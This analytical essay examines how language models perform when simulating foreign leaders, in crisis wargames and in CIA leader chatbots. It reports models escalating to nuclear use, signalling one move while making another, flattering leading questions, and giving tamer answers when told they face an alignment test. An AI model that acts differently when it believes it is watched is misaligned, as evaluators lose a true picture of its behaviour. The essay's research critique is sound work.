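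The models choose from 30 moves, ranging from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. Each move has a score between −95 and 1,000, but the models can't see the scores and have to work out from the descriptions alone which moves are more aggressive.

Each turn, the model assesses the situation and the opponent's honesty, then forecasts the opponent's next move. It then issues a signal, the move it claims it will make, and chooses its real action, which may be different. Both sides do this at the same time, and neither sees the other's signal or action until the turn is over. The next prompt lists what the opponent signalled and did over the last five turns. It also includes a slowly fading record of times when the opponent used or threatened nuclear force well beyond what it had signalled.

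A crisis game also needs a way to decide what the moves achieve, and Payne's game uses a short set of rules. The side that acts more aggressively gains territory, and the wider the gap in aggression, the more it gains. At nuclear levels, an action has a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more extreme, and only the side that took it knows it was an accident.

Other designs give the umpire more freedom. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) describes text-based games in which AI, people or both can run every stage. If a player can write any move, such as a secret message to an enemy general, the umpire has to decide whether the general replies. The result then depends on the umpire's view of the rival as well as the player's.

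### The studies of 2024

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, reports one of the early experiments. A policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, says they wanted to see how models would behave in conflicts without human oversight. They were asking whether it would be safe to let models make such decisions, not whether models could forecast a government's decisions.

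*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes the simulation design. Eight countries, all played by the same model, interacted for 14 simulated days. Each day they chose from 27 actions, and a language model then summarised the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three situations (a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each simulation ten times. They scored actions from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation.

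Every model escalated early, and none had de-escalated by the end. All tended to build up arms, and some escalated suddenly, even to nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base was the worst, and it was the only model not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce more of the kind they prefer. The lack of this training is a plausible explanation, though one comparison can't prove it. If so, the answers of a model playing a foreign leader would also reflect its developer's idea of a good answer.

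Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with human players in a fictional US-Chinese crisis. In the first version of their study, which had 107 experts (the later version had 214), teams played the game and models separately simulated the teams' responses. The researchers found considerable agreement between the models and the teams. But the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, according to Payne's summary, and the wording of the scenario strongly affected the models' choices. The models also failed to represent meaningful differences in character.

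This last failure matters most for leadership emulation. The point of emulating Xi is to learn how his decision might differ from someone else's in the same office. If a model plays a cautious leader and a reckless one in much the same way, it can at best show what most people would do in that situation. That might be enough for a case like Green's water dispute, in which students got the answer right without knowing the rulers, but it would not have helped with the two models of Saddam Hussein.

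### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne, of King's College London, published the most detailed of these experiments in February 2026. Three models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total and produced about 780,000 words of written reasoning. All three models are now out of date. By September 2026, Chupilkin was using GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, and newer models have appeared since.

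At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games, usually against military targets. Full-scale nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule escalated a lesser action it had chosen.

Because each model had to forecast its opponent before acting, the games also tested prediction. Payne measured the errors in points on the hidden scale:

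| Model | Average error | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51% | 8% |

GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents by 43 points on average, and Gemini overestimated them by 55. Claude's errors nearly cancelled out.

Payne calls the models generally accurate, which is a bit generous. On his scale, large-scale military exercises score 40 and a full-scale assault scores 80, so a model that forecast exercises when its opponent was about to invade would count as within 50 points. The figures also need a comparison with a simple rule, such as always predicting that the opponent will repeat its last move. In the game that GPT-5.2 played against itself, neither side did anything more extreme in 40 turns than announce that it was considering nuclear weapons. Forecasting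 such a steady opponent takes little skill, and that game supplied about 80 of the model's roughly 280 forecasts.

The worst errors came in games with a deadline. Nine games could run for up to 40 turns, while the other 12 had a deadline after 12 to 20 turns, when the side with more territory would win. The winners changed dramatically. These are the wins against other models:

| Model | No deadline | Deadline |
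|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained even while losing. Its most extreme action in a typical game scored 175, which means moving nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, that score rose to 900.

GPT-5.2's opponents did not expect it to escalate. In one game, Claude was close to total victory with one turn left. It took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a hint that its "resolve may be cracking", and predicted a nuclear test. GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won. In another game, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would stick to conventional war because it had held back for 18 turns. GPT-5.2 then chose several nuclear strikes, which the accident rule turned into a full-scale attack.

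American intelligence analysts made a similar mistake in 1962 when they judged Khrushchev's willingness to take risks from earlier crises. Past restraint is good evidence of future restraint only while the reasons for it remain. In a third game, Gemini wrote that the opponent's false alarms might hide a real attack, but it still forecast only a threat.

The deadlines may not have caused the reversal, because the crises Payne wrote them into also differed in other ways. In one, the players learned that they would probably survive if they struck first but would face annihilation if they hesitated. In another, leaders who lost would be executed or imprisoned. To isolate the effect of the deadlines, he would have to run the same crisis with and without one.

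### Why nobody made a concession

Eight of the 30 available moves were concessions, from symbolic gestures to surrender. No model chose any of them, even when losing badly. The mildest move any model made was to return its forces to their starting positions, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices.

Payne suggests that the models' training may have made concessions hard for them to choose, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. Either could be true, but the game also gave them little reason to concede. A side that backed down lost territory to one that did not. A game could end only with a decisive territorial lead, a surrender, an all-out nuclear exchange or the last turn, so the players could not end it by agreeing to a settlement. The crisis descriptions added to the pressure. In one, the players read that appearing weak would make their allies defect.

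Kennedy and Khrushchev, whom Alpha and Beta resemble, ended the Cuban crisis by trading concessions. Neither side could do this in Payne's game, because the menu included no exchanges. In that game, Thompson's forecast that Khrushchev would accept a way out he could present as a success would always have been wrong.

Another of Payne's results counts against emulation, though he reports it for a different reason. He worried that the models might be copying Cold War history, with Alpha as America and Beta as the Soviet Union, so he had each model play both sides. Each kept its own style whichever leader it played, even though Alpha's profile calls for moderate risk-taking and Beta's for high. If GPT-5.2 plays both leaders in the same style, the profile affects its play much less than the choice of model does.

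Naming a real country may affect a model's behaviour more than giving it a character sketch. In a study summarised by Elbaum and Panter, Jensen and colleagues gave seven models 400 scenarios and told them which country they were playing. The models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. Without a record of what those governments did in such situations, we can't tell whether the models showed insight into their behaviour or repeated a stereotype.

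### Do the models choose as people do?

Language models are easier to compare with human players than with real governments, because researchers can give models and players the same problem. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* compared six models with groups of students at American universities. The simulations covered the Middle East, the Arctic, the contest between the United States, China and Taiwan, and an American wildfire.

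In the first round, the models picked the same action as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time, with Gemini and Claude matching them most often. In the second round, the range fell to between 16 and 33 per cent. That is about as well as chance, since each decision had three to six options and a player choosing at random would have matched the students between 17 and 33 per cent of the time. The sample was small, with 63 decisions in the first round and 45 in the second, so differences of several percentage points mean little.

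These figures would be easier to judge if several groups of students had played each role. If two groups playing Beijing also agreed only a third of the time, the models did as well as another group of students would. If the groups usually agreed, the models missed something that people see.

Agreement was also highest on the wildfire, where the parties mostly wanted the same thing, and lowest on the Arctic, where Washington and the Europeans were quarrelling over Greenland. The Arctic crisis is closer to the rivalries a government would most want to forecast.

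*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) had eight models bargain over Greenland but had no human players for comparison. It states that "LLMs are not real leaders" and recommends giving students or experts the same roles and the same eight actions.

Human players outperformed language models in at least one direct contest, a tournament of Colonel Blotto reported in *Not Yet* (2026). In Colonel Blotto, players divide limited resources among several battlefields. In this tournament, each player spread up to 100 trips across nine states. In the usual version of the game, whoever commits more to a place wins it, so success depends on guessing what others will do. For example, a player who correctly expects an opponent to spread trips evenly, at about 11 per state, can win seven states by putting 14 trips into each. The tournament tested reasoning about opponents in general and required no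 knowledge of any particular leader or country.

### Prompts, settings and rules

Small changes to a game can alter its result as much as a change of leader might. Elbaum and Panter repeated the eight-country game with a small model, Mistral-7B, using only the neutral start. They changed its temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, and separately added short instructions to the prompt:

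| Version | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.0, original prompt | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Fifty words on how escalation happens | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The original version averaged 0.08 nuclear actions per country, or about two actions for every three simulated fortnights. With the instruction to consider de-escalation, there were none in ten runs.

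Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to keep language models out of national security work are premature. That is a fair conclusion for a staff officer who wants sensible options, although it rests on one small model. The same results are a problem for a forecaster, because the temperature setting has no counterpart in a rival government and the table doesn't show which version of the model most resembles Beijing's leadership. An analyst could cut the predicted escalation by more than half with one instruction, and the forecast would still seem impartial because a machine produced it.

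Chupilkin got a similar effect by adding a single sentence to the prompt. He asked 20 models to imagine leading a country and to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war. He varied the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Half of the 12,800 prompts began with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". This sentence lowered the average rating from about 21 to about 7, and every model gave lower ratings when it was included. One version of Gemini fell from 27 to almost zero.

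The sentence also changed the reasons behind the answers. The chance of success mattered most for 17 of the 20 models without it, but civilian deaths mattered most for 12 when it was included. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support. The weight they gave to civilian deaths showed no clear general increase.

Chupilkin tested only one blunt cue, a sentence telling the model that it is taking an alignment test. The real Xi gets no such message, and a forecaster can leave it out of the prompt, but a model may also recognise from other clues that a scenario is an exercise. A model that appears to be playing a foreign leader may therefore partly be giving the answer that its developer's evaluators would like.

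The goals a game sets may matter even more. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, Dustin League and William Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory staged a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states and let the players write their own moves and choose their own aims. The two sides avoided war, and avoided it again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons after the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

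They ran each version only a few times and say they can't explain why their results differ from Payne's. His players had a menu of moves and a score to win, while theirs at first had neither. They propose a few hundred runs with one fixed model and one scenario, to compare menus with free moves, and goals set by the game with goals the players choose. If nuclear use rose only when the game set a goal, the earlier results would reflect the game's design more than the models.

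Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, attribute more of the behaviour to the models' training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and few describe how to accept a limited defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and their private doubts rarely appear in training data. This explanation is consistent with the lack of concessions. It doesn't easily explain why League and Dawson's players kept the peace until they were ordered to win, since the training data was the same in all three versions.

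The umpire's effect is the least studied. Payne's rules discount threats against cities until one side has used a nuclear weapon, which rewards the first side to use one. In Rivera's game a language model wrote each day's summary, so a gloomy summary could have pushed all eight countries towards war. Researchers could measure the umpire's effect by recording one set of moves and having several umpires, human and machine, judge the consequences.

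### What a thousand runs can establish

The main argument for using models is speed. League and Dawson point out that a team can run hundreds of games in hours with models, while human players would need months for a few dozen. The team can also change one fact and play again, which is why the Pentagon paid for Ivan and Sam.

Repeating a simulation reduces random error but not bias. League and Dawson compare it to weighing a steak a hundred times while the butcher's thumb is on the scale. Suppose analysts ask a model 1,000 times how Beijing will respond to a new chip rule, and it retaliates in 700 runs. The 95 per cent confidence interval is narrow, about 67 to 73 per cent, but it covers only how often this model retaliates under this prompt. If Beijing actually retaliates against 30 per cent of such rules, forecasting 0.7 each time would give an average Brier score of 0.37, worse than the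 0.25 from always forecasting 0.5.

Ten groups of students differ in their habits and experience, whereas every copy of a model has the same bias. Using several models helps somewhat, but they are trained on much of the same text. If that text contains leaders' threats but few of their private doubts, averaging the models' answers will not remove the error.

Comparing policies instead of predicting outcomes avoids the problem only if the model's bias is the same for each policy. Suppose a model exaggerates retaliation by 40 percentage points whatever the rule, and retaliates in 70 per cent of runs against a strict rule and 50 per cent against a mild one. The 20-point difference is still correct. Chupilkin's experiment shows that a bias can vary. His added sentence halved the influence of domestic support, from 0.60 to 0.30 standard deviations. A model that gives too little weight to domestic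 support will also get the difference wrong between a rule that angers the Chinese public and one that few people notice.

The written reasoning has limits too. One attraction of Payne's study is that an analyst can read a simulated leader's stated reasons for escalating. He had the models write their assessments before they chose, so the text could at least have influenced the choice. Yet in the games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 accurately described how its position was getting worse and then did little about it. League and Dawson warn that models' accounts of their reasoning can be inconsistent or false. They also list other known faults, including poor long-term memory and invented facts, especially in long games.

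Models can also repeat familiar history. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic games in which France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened. A model that repeats the past like this will score well on old cases but fail to predict a leader who does something new, as Gorbachev did in 1988.

The language of the prompt may also matter when emulating Beijing. In a *Nature* paper that League and Dawson cite, Hannah Waight and colleagues found that models give more favourable answers about a government with strict press control when prompted in its country's language. Prompting in Chinese might therefore produce answers closer to what Chinese newspapers print than to how Chinese leaders think. This could repeat the mistake of Team B, which relied on official Soviet doctrine in 1976 and overestimated the Soviet threat.

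Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, objects that people forget things, hold grudges and know far less than a language model does. The difference in knowledge is a strong objection to using models for forecasting. A player who understood Washington better than Khrushchev did might have refused to put missiles in Cuba. A prompt, like a role sheet, can correct for this only if the analyst knows where the leader is mistaken.

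Panda and Reddie conclude that games between models provide data about models, and that the humans who still control nuclear weapons need separate study. They would use models to write scenarios, analyse the notes after a game and help a human red team think of moves the adversary might make. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on language models in open-ended wargames, likewise describes serious wargaming as a way for experts to explore the possible consequences of strategic decisions. A biased model can still be useful for exploring, since even one good idea in 50 runs is worth having.

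A government that wanted to use the same player for forecasting would need evidence these studies don't provide. It could get that evidence by fixing the model and prompt in advance, then scoring the model on the same unresolved questions as human role-players and tournament forecasters.

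## The CIA's chatbots of foreign leaders

In January 2025 the CIA disclosed that its analysts could question chatbots that imitate foreign presidents and prime ministers. The agency had spent about two years developing the tool, according to The Star's *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a reprint from The New York Times. Most of the crisis games have models play invented leaders, whereas this tool imitates real ones. The CIA could therefore compare the chatbots' answers with what those leaders later did, but it has published no such comparison.

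### What the agency has disclosed

The chatbot helps analysts write profiles of leaders. The CIA has not said which records the virtual leaders draw on, which language model runs them, or how often their answers prove right.

The benefit the CIA did mention was speed. Nand Mulchandani, then its chief technology officer, praised the chatbot as an app the agency had put into use in "a cheaper, faster fashion". The agency had hired him to make it easier for private companies to sell it technology, and it was declassifying some material so that they could compete for contracts. Nover noted in *Can the CIA's AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?* that the CIA wanted the public to know about the project. Because the CIA wanted to attract suppliers, it had good reason to advertise software it had built quickly, so the announcement provides very little evidence of the chatbot's accuracy.

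The most detailed account of related work, *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025), appeared in the CIA's journal that December. It describes wargames that the agency designs with In-Q-Tel, the investment fund it helped to found. In some of In-Q-Tel's experiments, language models played historical foreign leaders, using descriptions from public sources such as Wikipedia. Adding personas could change the course of a game significantly. This shows that the personas behaved differently from one another, but not that they behaved like the leaders.

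The article's evidence on accuracy is about AI assistants, not virtual leaders. After a six-player game in April 2025, everyone who answered a survey agreed that their assistant "seemed accurate", and three-quarters said that the assistants had helped them or their team. Three-quarters of six isn't a whole number, so probably only four players answered.

In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. No human took part, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that Ellis also promised analysts AI "coworkers" that would help with basic tasks but would not do their thinking. An analyst who asks a chatbot of Xi Jinping what Xi wants is already delegating some of that thinking.

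### Similar work in China

Chinese institutions have built related systems. The South China Morning Post reported that the Foreign Ministry was using an early one from the Chinese Academy of Sciences in the late 2010s. Scientific American's *Algorithmic Foreign Policy* describes a "geopolitical environment simulation and prediction platform" that processed large amounts of data and suggested policies to diplomats. In 2024 a military college in Shijiazhuang revealed a "virtual commander" for wargames. According to Chen, it imitated a human commander's experience, personality and flaws.

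Such reports call for caution, because Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* found that an earlier story in the same newspaper had misread a vague Chinese paper as linking a military laboratory's AI to commercial chatbots.

Purchasing records are better evidence of what the Chinese army wants. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* examines the army's procurement documents, and The Decoder reports that the army wants systems that can anticipate an adversary's movements. Officers already use AI to model enemy behaviour. But an order for such a system is no evidence that the supplier can deliver it.

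Other Chinese work targets individual Americans. Documents from the company GoLaxy listed dossiers on 2,000 public figures and at least 117 Republican members of Congress, according to The Record. The Cipher Brief reports that the company used AI to build psychological profiles. In 2026 Kat Cammack, a Republican congresswoman, claimed that China was deploying digital copies of every member of Congress. Garely points out in *Has China cloned your congressman?* that she offered no evidence.

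### Profiles before chatbots

The best-known success of CIA leader profiling came in 1978, when President Jimmy Carter was preparing to host Menachem Begin of Israel and Anwar Sadat of Egypt at Camp David. Carter told CIA analysts he wanted to be "steeped" in the two leaders' personalities. According to CSIS, he said in 2013 that the profiles had strengthened his resolve to seek a full peace treaty. Egypt and Israel signed one in 1979.

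Carter's praise is good evidence that the profiles were useful, but not that their forecasts were correct. He also spent 13 days with the two men and could correct his picture of them during that time. An analyst can't do this by questioning a virtual leader, because every reply is based on the same picture of the leader.

The CIA's profile of Jean-Bertrand Aristide, Haiti's exiled president, is the usual example of a failure. In 1993 the agency told members of Congress that he was mentally unstable, citing, among other evidence, a report that a Montreal hospital had treated him. The hospital had no record of him as a patient, but opponents of his return to power had used the profile against him. The fairness of the rest of the profile is still disputed. A chatbot given this profile would have played an unstable man convincingly, which might have seemed to confirm the diagnosis.

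General-purpose chatbots were poor at profiling foreign leaders in 2024. CSIS asked the leading ones what President William Ruto of Kenya might raise with President Biden, and judged the answers "unexceptional to unacceptable". ChatGPT predicted that Ruto would see a chance for "a new era of dynamic partnerships", which could describe almost any state visit. Models have improved greatly since, but a fluent answer that would suit any leader is still a warning sign.

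### How to build a virtual leader

The simplest virtual Xi needs only a prompt describing his career, aims and temperament. Brennan and colleagues found that written descriptions in the prompt gave them much more control over a persona than their choice of model did. However, the small model Mistral 7B often leaned towards diplomatic negotiation even when this was out of character, and the larger GPT-3.5 did so less.

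The builder can then add retrieval. A program converts each passage of Xi's speeches, and of any secret reports on him, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the analyst's question and copies the closest passages into the prompt. The virtual Xi can therefore use a new statement the day after Xi makes it.

Further training changes the model itself until its output resembles examples of the leader's speech or past choices. This may capture habits that are hard to describe, but the developer has to repeat the training as the leader changes, and nobody can easily trace an answer to a particular document.

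Discussing another of the CIA's AI tools, Mulchandani told Fortune (2024) that analysts needed to know "with absolute certainty where the information comes from". A written profile can attribute one claim to a trusted agent and another to a newspaper, but a virtual leader mixes retrieved passages, general knowledge and guesswork in the same confident tone. In the April 2025 wargame, only one of the six players asked the AI assistant for its sources.

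The best measurements of what each step adds come from American legislators, who publish a great deal. Helm, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress*, had a small model complete social media posts by 100 members. A second program then tried to tell the results from real posts. A score of 0 means that it could not tell them apart, and 1 means that it always could:

| Version | Average score |
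|---|---|
| Generic prompt | 0.57 |
| Prompt naming the member | 0.49 |
| Name plus a similar earlier post | 0.24 |
| Two sets of the member's real posts | 0.10 |

Retrieving an earlier post helped far more than the name did, and 16 of the 100 copies matched their originals as closely as the originals matched themselves. But the test was easier than forecasting, because the program chose the earlier post by its similarity to the post the model had to complete, and the model also received that post's opening words. A CIA analyst can't choose from Xi's old speeches this way without knowing what Xi will say next month.

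### Where the imitation goes wrong

Public speeches are the easiest material to collect, but leaders write them to have an effect. Garely observes that a machine trained on public data will reproduce the version of a politician that his advisers created. The problem is worse for China. In *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 articles from the Chinese military's newspaper and found that the number stating that a human commander must have final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Lim warns that the newspaper shows which positions the institution has endorsed, not what officers privately believe. A retrieval program would easily find those articles, and a chatbot imitating a general would present the official positions as his own beliefs.

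A government's actions can show when its statements are misleading. In 1973 CIA analysts inferred from Ethiopia's budget that its rulers might be "less worried than they say" about Somalia. A chatbot of Emperor Haile Selassie built only from his speeches would have sounded very worried.

The public record of a closed leadership is also thin and goes out of date. By January 2026, five of the six men whom Xi had appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 were gone. A virtual commission built from the 2022 membership would by then have been mostly useless, and there is little public material on how the remaining members argue in private. The model fills gaps in the record with what people usually write about Chinese leaders. The result may be a stereotype, which will seem lifelike to an analyst who already believes it.

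Developers train models partly on people's ratings, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. If an analyst asks a virtual Xi, "You can't risk looking weak before the congress, can you?", it may agree whether or not the real Xi would. The analyst can easily check for this by asking the opposite question in a fresh conversation. If the virtual Xi also agrees that he can't risk a quarrel before the congress, the analyst has learned nothing about Xi's priorities.

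The model's own values also affect its imitation, as the centre-left lean of the virtual European parliamentarians suggested. CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* found that off-the-shelf models have inconsistent and often escalatory preferences in crises. Using a Chinese model to imitate Chinese leaders would not solve this. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese model, shows worrying escalatory tendencies, but those come from how its developer trained it and are not evidence about Xi.

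A very faithful copy would create another problem, because it would lie as real leaders do. In September 1962, an accurate virtual Khrushchev would have denied sending missiles to Cuba if an American had asked him. An analyst would have learned more by having him chair a simulated meeting of his advisers and decide whether to send the missiles. Talking to a virtual president is therefore better suited to rehearsing a summit than to finding out what the real one is hiding.

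### Copies compared with the people themselves

Researchers have tested copies of ordinary people quite thoroughly, and *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. In one study, researchers interviewed 1,000 people in depth and gave the interviews to language models, which answered a standard social survey as those people. The copies matched people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Another team's copies reached 88 per cent on experiments in behavioural economics.

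These percentages are relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. If people do so 80 per cent of the time, a copy that scores 85 per cent matches them on only 68 per cent of questions. That is still a good result, but it depended on people who sat for long interviews and had little reason to deceive anyone, and Xi will not give the CIA interviews like that.

Simulated subjects also react to things that real people ignore. In a comparison with 156 published experiments, models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects found in people, but they also showed significant effects in up to 83 per cent of the cases where people had shown none. Suppose a government is considering 100 changes to its chip rules, half of which would alter Beijing's response. At those rates, a model would correctly flag about 40 of the 50 that matter and wrongly flag about 41 of the 50 that do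 not. About half of the changes it flagged would matter, the same share as in the original 100.

Helm and colleagues tested whether virtual copies of members of Congress could help predict how the members voted on 13 bills. For each bill, they asked every copy 20 questions, 20 times each, then predicted each member's vote from the real votes of the members whose copies gave the most similar answers. The median accuracy was 87 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for assuming that all members would vote with their party. The copies did better than that assumption on bills that split the parties.

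The method needed to know how most members had voted before it could predict the others' votes, so it could not have forecast whether a bill would pass. It is also unclear how much the copies added. The retrieved posts on their own predicted votes no better than always choosing the more popular side, at 62 per cent. The model must have supplied the rest of the accuracy, perhaps largely by recognising each member's name and party. Party would not distinguish members of the Politburo, who all belong to the same one, and the Politburo does not publish its votes.

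*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes the closest recent test of emulating a whole state, a wargame in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform had anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. When Norway tried to inspect it, the model sent armed coastguard ships, protested to the United Nations, stopped exports of Arctic crude and staged media footage of Norwegian aggression. The attachés and outside Russia specialists judged the model's play and recognised its mixture of legal claims and deniable pressure as Russian.

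They also found the virtual Russia too sensible. It never made a direct nuclear threat, contacted another head of state privately or acted disproportionately. Wolfe attributes this partly to the prompt, which penalised escalation and gave "the Putin regime" the most weight among Russian institutions but didn't describe Putin's temperament. Wolfe recommends adding a profile of the leader that includes triggers such as humiliation.

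That might help, but expert approval can't show whether it has. In September 1962, the best American analysts would have found a virtual Khrushchev who put missiles in Cuba implausible. If specialists believe that Putin is volatile, they will approve of a more volatile virtual Putin even if they are wrong.

### Standards for trusting a simulation

Hullman and colleagues distinguish three ways of using simulated subjects. In one, researchers check a model against people on one task and then trust it on related ones. Hullman's team considers this unsuitable for confirming a theory because it can't rule out systematic errors on the new task. In another, researchers use simulation to find ideas, which they then test on people. The CIA could easily do this by using a virtual leader to generate a possible motive and having analysts look for evidence of it.

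The third way, statistical calibration, uses real cases to correct the simulated ones. In its simplest form:

corrected average = simulated average for all cases + (real average − simulated average, in the cases with known outcomes)

Suppose a virtual Politburo retaliates against 65 per cent of 200 proposed chip rules. It also retaliated against 70 per cent of 20 earlier rules, while Beijing retaliated against only 40 per cent of them. Subtracting that 30-point difference gives a new estimate of 35 per cent. With only 20 real cases, the margin of error is roughly 20 points either way. The correction also assumes that the new rules resemble the old ones, and it applies to the average, so officials can't use it to identify which of the 200 rules would provoke Beijing.

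### Why history makes a poor test

A language model has probably been trained on accounts of how most Cold War crises ended, so testing a virtual leader on them can make a poor forecaster look excellent. Researchers call this contamination. The same problem probably affects the public dataset of 496 past crises that In-Q-Tel has connected to Snow Globe. Suppose analysts test a model on 40 old decisions. It has memorised 20 of the outcomes and gets all of those right, then correctly predicts 11 of the other 20. Its hit rate is 78 per cent, but the analysts should expect about 55 per cent on next year's decisions.

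A prompt can place a virtual Gorbachev in November 1988 and tell the model to ignore later events, but the model has still been trained on thousands of texts that report his troop cuts as fact. Disguising the names, as Green did, works less well on a model than on students, because the model is more likely to recognise the Soviet Union from a description of a nuclear superpower with a stalled economy and a new leader who preaches openness.

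The person who writes the prompt can also introduce hindsight. Anyone who builds a virtual Saddam Hussein today will mention his appetite for risk, which the best American estimate in July 1990 did not mention. That description would give even a model trained only on text from before the invasion of Kuwait an unfair advantage. A fair historical test would need a model, documents and a persona description that all predate the decision.

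Testing the model on events after its training data ends is much safer. Helm and colleagues used a model whose training data ended in March 2023, and Congress voted on almost all the bills in their study from mid-March onwards. Testers also have to stop retrieval from finding news of the outcome. A sharp drop in accuracy after the training date would suggest that the earlier successes came from memory. The cleanest method is to record the forecast before the leader decides. But a foreign leader may make only a few important decisions a year, and by the time there are enough to score, the CIA will probably have replaced the model.

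### Asking for the odds instead

An analyst could ask a model for the probability that China will restore its minerals ban by a certain date, instead of asking it to imitate Xi. The model can then start from the base rate and adjust for news, as the tournament forecasters did, without having to reproduce Xi's mistakes or withhold what he would keep secret.

Language models were already fairly good at forecasting in 2024. Danny Halawi and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built a system that searched for news and gave probabilities on questions from forecasting websites, using only questions published after its model's training data ended. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.179, against 0.149 for the combined forecasts of the websites' human users. Current models are far stronger, so that gap is out of date. The test also covered many kinds of questions, and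 skill at forecasting elections or share prices may not carry over to predicting a secretive Politburo.

Direct forecasting also has a weakness, because a model that starts from how often leaders do something will usually give a low probability to an unprecedented decision, as American analysts did before Gorbachev's cuts. A virtual leader with the right unusual belief might suggest such a decision when a forecaster would not think of it. The forecaster can then judge how likely the real leader is to hold that belief.

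The CIA could compare the two methods by giving the same model the same documents and getting its forecast of each decision in three ways: by asking directly, by counting what a virtual leader decides in 50 runs, and by asking directly with the virtual leader's arguments included in the prompt. If including the arguments did not improve the direct forecasts' score over several dozen decisions, the virtual leader would add nothing to the forecasts, though it might still be useful for rehearsing meetings. The agency could publish the three scores without naming any of the leaders.

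## Exercises in which people play Beijing in an AI race

Since 2018, researchers have run exercises with human players to explore how Washington and Beijing might behave as AI grows more powerful. In some, a person or team makes China's decisions. In others, the organisers write China's moves beforehand and every player is on the American side.

### Intelligence Rising

Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State universities designed the game Intelligence Rising to let decision-makers "stress-test their assumptions" about AI, according to *Intelligence Rising*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The game began as a free-form exercise, and the designers gave it firmer rules in 2019.

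Players represent the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop AI that would transform the world. A facilitator runs the game, and players can act openly or in secret. In one game, two people played the United States, two others ran Tencent and Alphabet, and one played China. The China player had played before and soon began spending heavily on secret moves.

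The real Chinese government might do the same, but so might anyone who had learned that secrecy helps in this game. The organisers could test which explanation is right by giving the role first to China specialists who had never played, and then to experienced players who knew little about China.

Giving Chinese companies their own players is a good idea, because much of China's response to a foreign rule depends on what its firms do. But a single player for the whole government can't show how the ministries, the armed forces and Xi might disagree.

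In a later review of 43 games, the three lead facilitators reported that AI races were destabilising, that players reached international agreements but struggled to maintain them, and that cybersecurity mattered a great deal. They also thought that cooperation between states was crucial to avoiding catastrophe.

These lessons rest on the judgement of the facilitators, who also influence what happens when players race or sign a treaty. If they already believe that races end badly, their rulings may make races end badly, and playing the game 43 times won't correct that bias.

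### RAND's scripted crises

RAND runs exercises called "Day After AGI". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but it often means AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a person. Girven, a RAND researcher involved in the exercises, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 hours of play.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises in which 10 to 16 people spend two hours playing senior members of the US National Security Council. They hear about a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, discuss options that their staffs have supposedly prepared, and recommend a response to the president. In a second turn, the crisis develops, usually for the worse. Nobody plays Beijing, so the players never find out how a Chinese team would have responded to their recommendations.

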